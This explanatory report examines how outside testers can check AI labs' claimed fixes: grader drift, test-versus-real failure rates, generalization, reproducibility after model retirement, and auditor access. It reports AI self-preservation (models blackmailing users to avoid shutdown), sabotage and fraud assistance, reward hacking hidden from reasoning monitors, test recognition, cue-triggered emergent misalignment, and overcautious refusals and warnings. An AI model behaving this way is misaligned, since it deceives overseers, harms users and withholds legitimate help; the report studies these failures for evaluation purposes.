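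*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* argues that a grader's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. That is right about the direction of a change, but the formula shows that the measured change is still smaller than the real one. A bigger problem is that the biases may change when the chatbot does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one model to grade two others on biology questions. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

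An update meant to make a chatbot more caring will probably also change the tone and length of its answers, and a grader may be more lenient toward a warm answer regardless of what the answer recommends. People should therefore check a sample of answers from both versions. If the question is only whether the failure rate is now below some limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that uses a small human-graded sample to adjust the limit for the grader's errors.

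### When the grader itself changes

A grader that runs on a company's API can change over time, just as the chatbot can. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays and compared an older and a newer version of a model in five cases. Strictness changed in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One grader became unavailable in the middle of the study. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an upgrade of a small Mistral model that had been reviewing research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could hardly tell them apart. Neither study involved grading chatbot safety, but the same problem could affect a tester who graded July's answers in July and September's in September.

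Grading the saved answers from both periods together, with one version of the grader, mostly solves this. Williams and colleagues had to do something similar at OpenAI, recomputing GPT-5's test scores because the company's graders had changed since the original system card.

In a series that runs for years, regrading everything may be too expensive. The tester can instead keep a fixed set of human-graded answers, called anchors, and have the current grader score them at regular intervals. The chatbot can't affect these old answers, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. In Li's experiments, this method detected a change of grader version in all 60 runs and never misattributed it to the product. Sunkavalli detected four of the five version changes with as few as 20 anchor essays.

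### Test rates and real rates

A perfectly executed test measures how often the chatbot fails on the tester's prompts, but users send different ones. A fix could cut failures from 40% to 5% when users mention suicide explicitly but raise them from 10% to 12% when they only hint at it. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of message, the failure rate would fall by about two thirds, from 25% to 8.5%. If only one in twenty such messages from users is explicit, the actual failure rate would rise from 11.5% to 11.65%.

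OpenAI warned in October 2025 that the error rates on its hard mental health prompts did not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues later compared the company's tests on deliberately difficult prompts with the rates they measured in ChatGPT after release. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests got the direction of change right seven times, about as often as guessing would. The table shows three cases in which the test result and the real rate moved in opposite directions.

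| Type of disallowed answer | Models compared | Failures on the difficult prompts | Real rate per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 4.1% to 2.1% | 19.7 to 24.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |

If OpenAI had announced GPT-5.2 as a fix for sexual content, its own test would have supported the claim even though the problem became more common among users. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations as tests in each of six groups of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

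Live traffic is also a noisy measure of a fix. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Users' questions and system prompts both change. A lab can control for the questions by taking real conversations from before an update and having the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues used this method to predict the direction of the change in 12 of the same 13 cases.

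Outsiders don't have those conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had several OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of them. The failure rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. That is good for old data, and accurate enough to distinguish a problem that affects one answer in a thousand from one that affects one in a hundred thousand. But a 65% cut is a change by a factor of 2.9, about as large as the average error. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given category, they were right 64% of the time. They would probably do better on a change as large as 65%. They also ran the models with OpenAI's full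 set of safeguards, which an outsider who replays the chats through the API wouldn't be testing.

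## Does a fix hold beyond the prompts it was tested on?

A tester can measure a real improvement and still be wrong about what users get. The fix may work only on the prompts people complained about, or it may fail in longer conversations, other languages or other products. It may also make the system refuse harmless requests, or the bad behavior may continue in a form the test doesn't measure.

### Fixing the reported question

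In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. The summaries ignored factors such as age, sex and ethnicity, so a sick person could have thought their results were normal. Google stopped showing summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar question. But "lft reference range", where "lft" stands for liver function test, still produced one, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*.

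A tester who repeated only the reported questions would have concluded that the fix worked completely. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* described the removal as selective. Google may have blocked phrases one at a time or been partway through a broader removal, since checks a few hours later found no summaries for any of the variations. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chat-style search, so a full re-test would have to include those answers. Removing a summary also doesn't show that the system would now give the correct ranges.

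Labs can make an equally narrow correction in training. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether an AI agent turns against the people it works for, and Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled that test. Misbehavior on the test fell, but scores on a separate automated audit did not improve. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

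### The same model in a new context

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues deliberately gave models a fault and then tried to prevent or repair it. They created the fault by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with security holes, which can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the faulty training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

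| Remedy | Model | Bad answers to plain questions | Bad answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 80% of the training data ordinary helpful chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Making 80% of the training data ordinary helpful chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on 10,000 ordinary chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Stating in the training prompts that the insecure code had a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

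Retraining afterwards is the closest of these remedies to an announced fix, and it worked best. It left about one bad answer in 240, even with the cue. A tester who collected 300 answers with the cue would still have a 29% chance of seeing no bad ones. The experiments were small and artificial, but the remedies were worth using because they reduced misbehavior with the cue as well as without it.

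The cue can be harmless in itself. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a bad answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Testers should therefore ask plain questions about a problem and also recreate the circumstances in which people first noticed it, such as the kind of task, document or hidden instructions.

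New situations can also reveal failures that an older test didn't cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial progress on scenarios from a year earlier in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. It also describes four other failures by leading models in new simulated settings, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A good score on the blackmail scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles fraud. The results don't show that the blackmail fix caused the new failures, because the older models might have failed these tests as well.

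Labs disagree about how far better training can solve this. Anthropic found that documents about its written principles for Claude, and stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behavior in situations very different from the training material. OpenAI reported less encouraging results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, after adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to a model's training. The choice of documents affected behavior in situations close to the training material, but in chat tests both kinds led to similar scores, and in tests of agents neither made a difference. The two companies used different methods, so both results could be right. Outsiders usually don't know how a lab trained a fix, and they can't assume it will carry over to new situations.

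Testers should check long conversations separately. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew. Kirgis and colleagues saw that pattern in GPT-4o. To check for it, a tester should test single answers and 20-turn conversations with the same opening messages, then compare how much behavior changed after the fix in each.

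There is less evidence on whether a fix holds across languages. Lipphardt and colleagues found that moderation varied with language and location, but they did not test a fix. A tester can have fluent speakers rewrite some of the prompts in other languages and grade the answers, because a hint about suicide may be lost in a literal translation. Grok is the clearest example of a fix that did not hold across products. The restrictions reduced sexualized images in its public replies, but the separate app and website continued to make them.

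### When a fix goes too far

A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful prompts. Most overcorrection is less obvious. For example, ChatGPT for Teens offered crisis resources in ordinary conversations about ADHD.

The number of unnecessary warnings can be large even when the rate looks small. Suppose users mention feeling low in 10,000 conversations, and 100 of these users are in danger. A fix raises the share of users in danger who get a crisis line from 60% to 90%, but also raises the share among everyone else from 2% to 12%. It gives the crisis line to 30 more people who need it and 990 more who don't. A test that included only users in danger would find the first number and miss the second. Some people would accept that trade, but they can't judge it unless the tester reports both numbers.

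Testers can measure overcorrection by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks similar. For Grok, one prompt might ask it to undress the person in a photograph and the other to change the color of the person's coat. If Grok refuses the first request and carries out the second, the safeguard is working as intended. If both fail, either the safeguard is too broad or the image editor is broken. Reuters could have used such pairs to interpret the generic errors its reporters received.

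A fix can also overcorrect a model's tone, and undoing the overcorrection can bring back the original problem. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less than GPT-4o did, and many users found it cold when it came out in August 2025. On August 15, OpenAI announced that it had made the model warmer and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A tester who had checked the flattery fix the week before would have needed to check it again.

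### When the behavior moves out of view

Labs scan their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well in training without properly doing the task. For instance, it might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

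By the end of the run, the model mentioned shortcuts much less but did not take fewer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% *more* frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

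Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise means it took 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted words in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the behavior itself probably became more common.

For comparison, Google hid the reasoning from the scoring in a similar run, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore likely caused the silence about shortcuts. But this was one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the Gemini that people use. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already warned of this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an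 example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Outsiders can make the same mistake if they measure a sign of the behavior instead of the behavior. If a lab trains a chatbot to stop writing "great question", a tester who counts compliments will find less flattery even if the chatbot still approves of a user's plan to stop taking their medication. Graders should judge what an answer endorses or helps the user do. For code, they should run the program on inputs that the model hasn't seen.

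### Volkswagen's recall

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met US pollution limits only during official tests. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that the cars' software turned the emissions controls on for the tests and off in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The official test used laboratory rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, although both had met it in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty equipment was unlikely to explain the Volkswagen results.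 According to Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device, VW responds*, these findings prompted the US Environmental Protection Agency and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. CARB began testing the update itself in May 2015 and found that a recalled car polluted less on the road than before but still far more than it should have. CARB then created a laboratory test that repeated one part of the official driving pattern, and the car's emissions kept rising as the test went on. In September, after the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what the software did. The following January, CARB rejected another of the company's proposed repairs (CARB, *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

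Volkswagen shipped its 2014 fix, which reduced emissions. Repeating the official test would have been useless because the cars already passed it. CARB found the remaining problem by testing the cars in ordinary conditions and then changing the laboratory test.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize the test, but a chatbot could behave better under test without anyone intending it. Anthropic's experiment suggests that training on prompts that resemble the usual tests can cause this. Models can also sometimes recognize tests, which Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers in a section. In either case, an outsider would see good test results alongside continuing complaints from users.

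### Making a test hard to anticipate

If a lab knows the test prompts in advance, a perfect score shows only that the system can handle those prompts. A tester can estimate the failure rate for a large pool of prompts the lab hasn't seen by drawing from it at random, whatever the lab prepared for. A system that fails on 10% of the pool would pass all 30 randomly chosen prompts only about 4% of the time, but it would pass 30 known prompts every time if the lab had patched each one.

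After the Volkswagen scandal, the California Air Resources Board told carmakers that it would begin using enhanced test procedures for diesel cars. Chatbot testers can start by not publishing their prompts, but this protects the test only partly, because the lab's servers receive every prompt they send. A tester who sends the same 200 unusual questions from one account every month has in effect given them to the lab. Test sessions are harder to pick out if they resemble ordinary use, so the tester can spread prompts over several accounts and days and place each one in a conversation where a user might write it.

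Prompts also have to be replaced as they become known. But if a tester uses one set before a fix and a different set afterwards, the second may simply be easier. Random assignment solves this:

1. Write 600 different prompts before the fix and split them at random into sets A and B.
2. Send only set A before the fix, and publish it with the results.
3. After the fix, send both sets and grade all the answers together.

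Suppose the chatbot failed on 20% of set A before the fix, and afterwards failed on 5% of set A and 13% of set B. Because the split was random, set B's failure rate before the fix would probably also have been about 20%. The fix therefore cut failures by three quarters on the published prompts and by about a third on new ones. With 300 prompts in each set, neither the drop on new prompts nor the gap between the sets is likely to be due to chance. The tester would then retire set A and write a new set for the next round.

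User reports, which exposed GPT-4o's flattery, provide a check that neither the lab nor the tester designed. Complaint counts are a poor measure because they rise with news coverage and the number of users, but their details can show what a test is missing. If a tester finds almost no failures while users keep posting new ones, the tester should look for what the posts have in common, such as a long chat history or an uploaded photograph, and add it to the test.

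Who runs the test also matters. A lab that hires the testers, approves the prompts or knows the date can prepare for the test even if it doesn't mean to. Independent testers can choose the prompts and the date themselves, and can publish a bad result. But they may have their own reasons to find failures, so they should write down the grading rule before they start.

If testers keep the details of a test secret, the lab can't reproduce the failures they report, so it can't repair or dispute them. OpenAI could object to Common Sense Media's test of parental alerts only because it knew how the testers had set up their accounts. Without the prompts and full answers, a lab also can't show that a grader misread a reply or that a tester used the wrong version.

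A reasonable compromise is for the tester to give the lab a random half of the failures, with the full conversations, times and account settings, and keep the other half for the re-test. The lab can then reproduce the problem, and the tester can check whether the fix works on conversations the lab didn't receive. The tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the whole set at the start to show that the second half wasn't chosen later to embarrass the lab.

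Some failures are too dangerous for a tester to withhold examples from the lab. If a chatbot is suggesting tall buildings to suicidal users, the tester should send the lab every example at once and write new prompts for the re-test.

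## How can a finding be reproduced after the model has changed?

A lab that receives a report of a harmful answer will usually send the same prompt again to check it, but it often gets a different result even if the model hasn't changed. If a prompt produces the harmful answer 1% of the time, a lab that sends it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. By the time anyone else tries, the lab may have replaced the model, and then nobody outside the lab can repeat the original test.

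### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Most of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Some APIs let a tester turn this off by setting the temperature to zero, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the remaining variation mainly to how servers group requests.

Servers process many users' requests together in batches because this is faster. The size of a batch depends on how busy the service is, and it affects how the chip divides up the long sums inside the model, which can change the order in which numbers are added. The order matters because computers keep only a limited number of digits. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.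 Other people's traffic can therefore slightly alter a model's scores for the next token, and when the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is most likely.

Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After a split like this, the model is continuing different text, so the answers diverge further. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

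Batch-invariant routines are slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, they raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 with some optimization. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one request that needed a repeatable answer forced its whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why companies use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

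More recent systems slow the model much less. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) both keep most of the usual fast routines and control the shape of the batch instead. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few batch-dependent values that determine which routine the software picks. Each token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in existing deterministic modes. With so small a slowdown, a lab could plausibly offer a repeatable mode for audits. It would have to control more than the arithmetic, though, because the software that schedules requests and stores earlier text can also change the result (*Vosti*, 2026), as can a different chip.

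### What seeds and fingerprints guarantee

A seed is a number that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence each time. OpenAI (2023) told developers who wanted repeatable answers to reuse the same seed and settings, then check that the system fingerprint, its label for the current configuration, hadn't changed. Even then, it promised only "mostly deterministic" outputs. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can differ even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers usually vary more. A seed repeats the random choices but doesn't affect rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. As the Feynman test shows, each extra token is another chance for this to happen.

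A changed fingerprint doesn't prove much either, because it can change when the tester alters a setting or OpenAI updates its servers. Ristea and Mavroudis saw dozens of fingerprints under a single dated model name. OpenAI is also phasing out both tools. Developers in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* noted that OpenAI had marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

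Abraham and Bucknall distinguish deterministic control from reproducible replay. A seed can reduce random variation, but only while the model snapshot is still available.

### Repeating a run or repeating a finding

Suppose a tester found 60 bad answers in 300, or 20%. Someone could repeat that finding on the same version by getting a similar rate, without repeating the run itself, which would require the same 300 answers word for word. Chance alone would usually put a second sample of 300 between about 14% and 26%, so 52 bad answers would support the finding. The rate is usually what matters, because a lab's claim about a fix is nearly always about how often something happens.

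Testing the current version shows only whether the behavior is still there. A rate of 7% now doesn't contradict the original 20%, because a successful fix would lower the rate. A lab therefore can't rebut a finding about July's version by testing September's, and a tester can't use the July finding to show that September's version is still bad.

| Model tested | Same answers word for word | Similar rate on the same version | Test of the current version |
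|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the tester's own machine | Yes, with deterministic software and the same hardware | Yes | Yes, if the developer has released a newer one |
| Dated snapshot still in the API | Not reliably | Yes, if the provider has kept it unchanged | Yes |
| Retired snapshot or replaced app version | No | No | Yes |

Once a closed model is no longer available, other people can still regrade the saved answers and check the calculations, but they can't collect new answers from it.

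### What retirements have done to research

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of that group had used at least one model whose retirement the company had announced, and 34.3% had used one that was already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies had been shut down. These counts are approximate because only 14% of the mentions named a snapshot. For the rest, the researchers relied on family names such as "GPT-4", and a company may retire members of a family at different times. For example, OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of the oldest GPT-4o snapshot for October 2026 and of two others for January 2027.

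*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that 42% of the models named in biomedical abstracts had retired by publication or were due to retire within two years of it. A third of the 172 papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The 42% figure is already out of date because it was calculated with no retirement date for GPT-4o, the second most common model, and OpenAI announced one in October.

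Missing code and data may be a bigger obstacle to reproducing a finding than changes to the model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of those had materials complete enough to run. The other 64 could not be re-run, whether or not the model had changed. The researchers could not fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

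The models used in the best-known tests of announced fixes are now being retired. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1, which Dai and colleagues tracked for unexplained refusals, on January 14, 2027. The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 is already no longer available. The GPT-4o snapshots still on OpenAI's retirement list date from 2024. Developers had received the flattering version through the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that this alias would close that month.

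### What to record

The record may soon be all that is left of a test, so it has to contain enough for an outsider to check the work. Dong and colleagues propose that authors report the exact model version, how they accessed it, any retirement date and the cost. They also ask authors to plan for the model's retirement by publishing the raw outputs, naming an open-weight substitute with its own baseline score, or acknowledging that exact replication will be impossible.

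A tester checking a fix needs to record the time of every answer. OpenAI moved the alias "chat-latest" to a newer model on November 24, 2026, so a record with only the alias and the month would not show which model had answered. The lab's own statements need dates too, because labs edit their pages. OpenAI, for instance, updated its help page on parental alerts in response to Common Sense Media's test. For each score in their study of providers, Abraham and Bucknall saved the web address, the date they visited it and the exact wording, which is a good practice for testers to copy.

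The tester can lodge a hash of the record with a third party, such as a time-stamping service or a research archive, to prove the record's date and that nobody has altered it since. Lodging the baseline's hash before the lab announces anything also shows that the tester didn't choose the baseline to fit the announcement. But a hash doesn't prove that the transcripts are genuine, since a tester could lodge a hash of invented ones. Screen recordings help show that they are genuine, as do the request IDs that some APIs return, which the lab can look up in its logs.

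The open-weight substitute can serve as the unchanged control in every round, though it can't show how the retired model behaved. On the same machine with deterministic software, it should produce identical text each time. If the text changes, the prompts, settings or software have changed. If the text is the same but the scores change, the graders have become stricter or more lenient. The substitute has to misbehave fairly often to be useful, because a model that never fails would score zero even if the graders had stopped noticing failures. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving the weights alongside the paper.

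Here is an invented record for a lab's claim that its chatbot no longer approves when users stop taking their medication.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Announcement of October 20, 2026: web address, exact wording and archived copy |
| Grading rule | "Approves of stopping a prescribed drug without suggesting a doctor", fixed on September 1 |
| Prompts | 300 different prompts in full, each in a new chat |
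| Surface, accounts and region | Website; three new adult accounts on the free plan; Ohio, US |
| Reported model name | "Instant" in the menu, with no version number |
| Settings | Default personality; memory and web search off; no control over temperature |
| Time | Baseline September 8–10, repeat baseline September 15–17, re-test October 27–29; time of each answer to the second |
| Transcripts | All 900 conversations, with the saved web pages |
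| Raw grades | Every grade from two people who did not know the dates, and how they settled disagreements |
| Bad answers | 54, 57 and 24 out of 300 (18%, 19% and 8%) |
| Open-weight reference | Model name, hash of its weights, software version and chip; identical text in each round, with 45, 46 and 45 bad answers out of 300 |
| Proof of date | Hash of both baselines lodged on September 18, and of the full record on November 5 |
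| After retirement | Old version already gone; all answers published |

Between the first baseline and the re-test, the rate fell by 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15. The two baselines differed by only 1 point and the reference model's scores barely moved, so neither ordinary variation nor a change in the grading is likely to explain the drop. In 2028, someone could regrade the 900 answers, run the reference model to check their test setup, and send the 300 prompts to whatever model the lab was then serving. They would still need the lab's logs to prove which version had answered in September.

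### Keeping the old versions

Labs could make these findings repeatable by keeping old snapshots, which is the easier part, and letting researchers use them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a low-cost step and listed lost research on past models among the harms of retiring them, but it did not promise anyone access. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi objected that the weights' survival would depend on the company's, and suggested that Anthropic commit to having someone else take them over if it failed.

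Keeping old models available adds to a lab's costs, which Anthropic says grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. So far it has made one exception to withdrawing retired models, described in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through the API. It has not committed to doing this for other models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users loved it and because it was the company's best-aligned model when it came out. Those reasons don't favor keeping the versions that behaved badly, which are the ones someone checking a fix needs.

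OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model, but doesn't promise to preserve it. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized ones, including the chat variants closest to ChatGPT, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown through OpenAI's sales team, but that is an unlikely route for an academic or a small nonprofit. Notice can be shorter in the app, where OpenAI gave users 30 days before removing GPT-4.5.

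*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October 7 proposal by users who miss GPT-4o. They asked OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights, without the training data or methods. The campaigners mainly want the model back, but a release would also let anyone repeat old tests on it. However, OpenAI could never withdraw the weights, and people could run the model without ChatGPT's safeguards. These are serious objections to releasing a version that a lab replaced because it was harmful.

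It would be cheaper and safer for the lab to load an old snapshot for a few days when approved researchers ask for it. The lab would also have to restore the system prompt, router and classifiers of the time, or the researchers would be testing something that users never had. If the researchers had saved enough answers from the original test, they could check for themselves whether the lab had loaded the right version by comparing those answers with new ones using model equality testing. A clear mismatch would show that something was different.

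## What access do outside testers have, and what would they need?

Outsiders need the lab's help to bring back a retired version and to get much of the other evidence about a fix. Most have only black-box access, as any customer does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this access as the minimum an audit needs, because it produces evidence about the actual system. The paper overstates the case when it calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", since the app can behave differently from the API used for testing.

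*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for two deeper kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's inner workings, such as its weights, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers how the lab built and deployed the model, including code, documentation and internal test results. The table shows which of a lab's five claims about a fix each kind of access could confirm.

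| Access | The lab deployed the change | It reached the people affected | It reduced the behavior | The reduction lasted | It caused no new harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Only that something changed | For the accounts tested | On the tester's prompts, with an earlier baseline | If testing continues | For the side effects tested |
| API | Only that something changed | No | In the API, with a baseline or an old snapshot | If testing continues | For the side effects tested, in the API |
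| Research copy of the consumer product | Only that something changed | No | On the tester's prompts, for many kinds of user | If testing continues | For the side effects tested |
| Old and new versions side by side | No | No | On the tester's prompts, with no earlier baseline | No | For the side effects tested |
| Counts from real conversations | Partly | Yes | In actual use | If the counts continue | For harms visible in conversations |
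| Weights, configuration and deployment records | Yes | Yes | Not by themselves | Only that the fix stayed in place | No |

### What any customer can test

Testing the public app adds almost no risk for the lab, because testers see only what customers see. Unlike deeper access, it also lets testers stay anonymous, so the lab can't give them special treatment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, points out that such treatment would undermine a test of a company's platform-wide safeguards.

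The API lets testers send far more prompts and sometimes choose a dated snapshot. But Brundage and colleagues list several ways a provider can unintentionally spoil a test. It may allow too few requests per hour, update the model halfway through, or switch to a weaker version when its servers are busy. Labs mainly worry that a competitor will use the API to collect answers in bulk and train its own model on them.

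### A research copy of the consumer product

Many fixes work only in the app, where testing is slow. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers of consumer health chatbots give researchers an API that reproduces the product people use. With it, a tester could set a user's age, country, subscription and chat history, then send thousands of prompts through the real system prompt, router and classifiers. For example, to test ChatGPT's Health feature, which can draw on a user's medical records, a tester could invent a hundred patients, change one detail in each record, and see whether the advice changed when it should.

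According to Pu and colleagues, independent researchers have no way to do this at scale. Using invented patients avoids most of the privacy risk, but there is also a security risk, because anyone who can send thousands of prompts through the real safety filters can search for wording that gets past them. A lab would therefore probably limit the interface to vetted researchers.

The copy might also differ from the product. Wang and colleagues cite research on social media platforms suggesting that data supplied to researchers may not match what users see. A tester should therefore send some of the same prompts through ordinary accounts and compare the answers. If about 10% of answers are bad, 300 answers from each source would reveal a mismatch of more than about 5 percentage points, but could easily miss a smaller one.

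### The old and new versions side by side

If a lab keeps the old version running for outside testers, the testers can send each prompt to both versions within the same minute. They then don't need a baseline from before the announcement, and other changes to the service are much less likely to distort the comparison. With this access, Common Sense Media could have found out whether ChatGPT's teen mode or a new underlying model had changed the replies in August 2026.

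Testers learn even more if they can switch individual safeguards off. Suppose a lab says it has retrained a model to stop giving dangerous medical advice, and has also added a safety classifier. In this invented example, a tester collects 300 answers under each of the four combinations:

| Share of bad answers | Classifier off | Classifier on |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20% | 8% |
| New weights | 18% | 7% |

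The classifier accounted for nearly all of the drop in bad answers, and the small improvement from retraining could be chance. People who use the model through a product without the classifier would therefore have gained little or nothing, even though the report that bad answers had fallen from 20% to 7% was accurate.

Customers can already use dated API snapshots to compare versions of some models, but they can't compare whole versions of a consumer app. Labs have given a few evaluators "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Such a model could do serious harm if it leaked, as could an old version that a lab withdrew because it was unsafe. Opening access to helpful-only models or retired snapshots for only a few days would reduce this risk.

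### Counts from real conversations

Only records of real use can show how often a rare failure happens to users. They can also show whether a fix reached the right people, for example what share of conversations about suicide the new version answered. OpenAI's estimates of 65 to 80% came from such records, and outsiders could not check the figures.

A lab could let outsiders check such figures without handing over the conversations:

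1. The tester writes the grading rule and chooses the dates.
2. The lab draws random samples of relevant conversations from before and after the fix.
3. A grader that the tester has approved runs on the lab's servers.
4. The lab releases only the number of bad answers in each sample, with a little random noise added.

The noise protects users because even a count can reveal something about one person if someone already knows about everyone else in the sample. A technique called differential privacy sets how much noise to add. If each person contributes at most one conversation, the lab can publish

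$$\tilde c=c+\text{Laplace}(1/\varepsilon)$$

where c is the true count and Laplace(1/ε) is a random number centered on zero. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε = 1, including or removing one person's conversation changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 2.7, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

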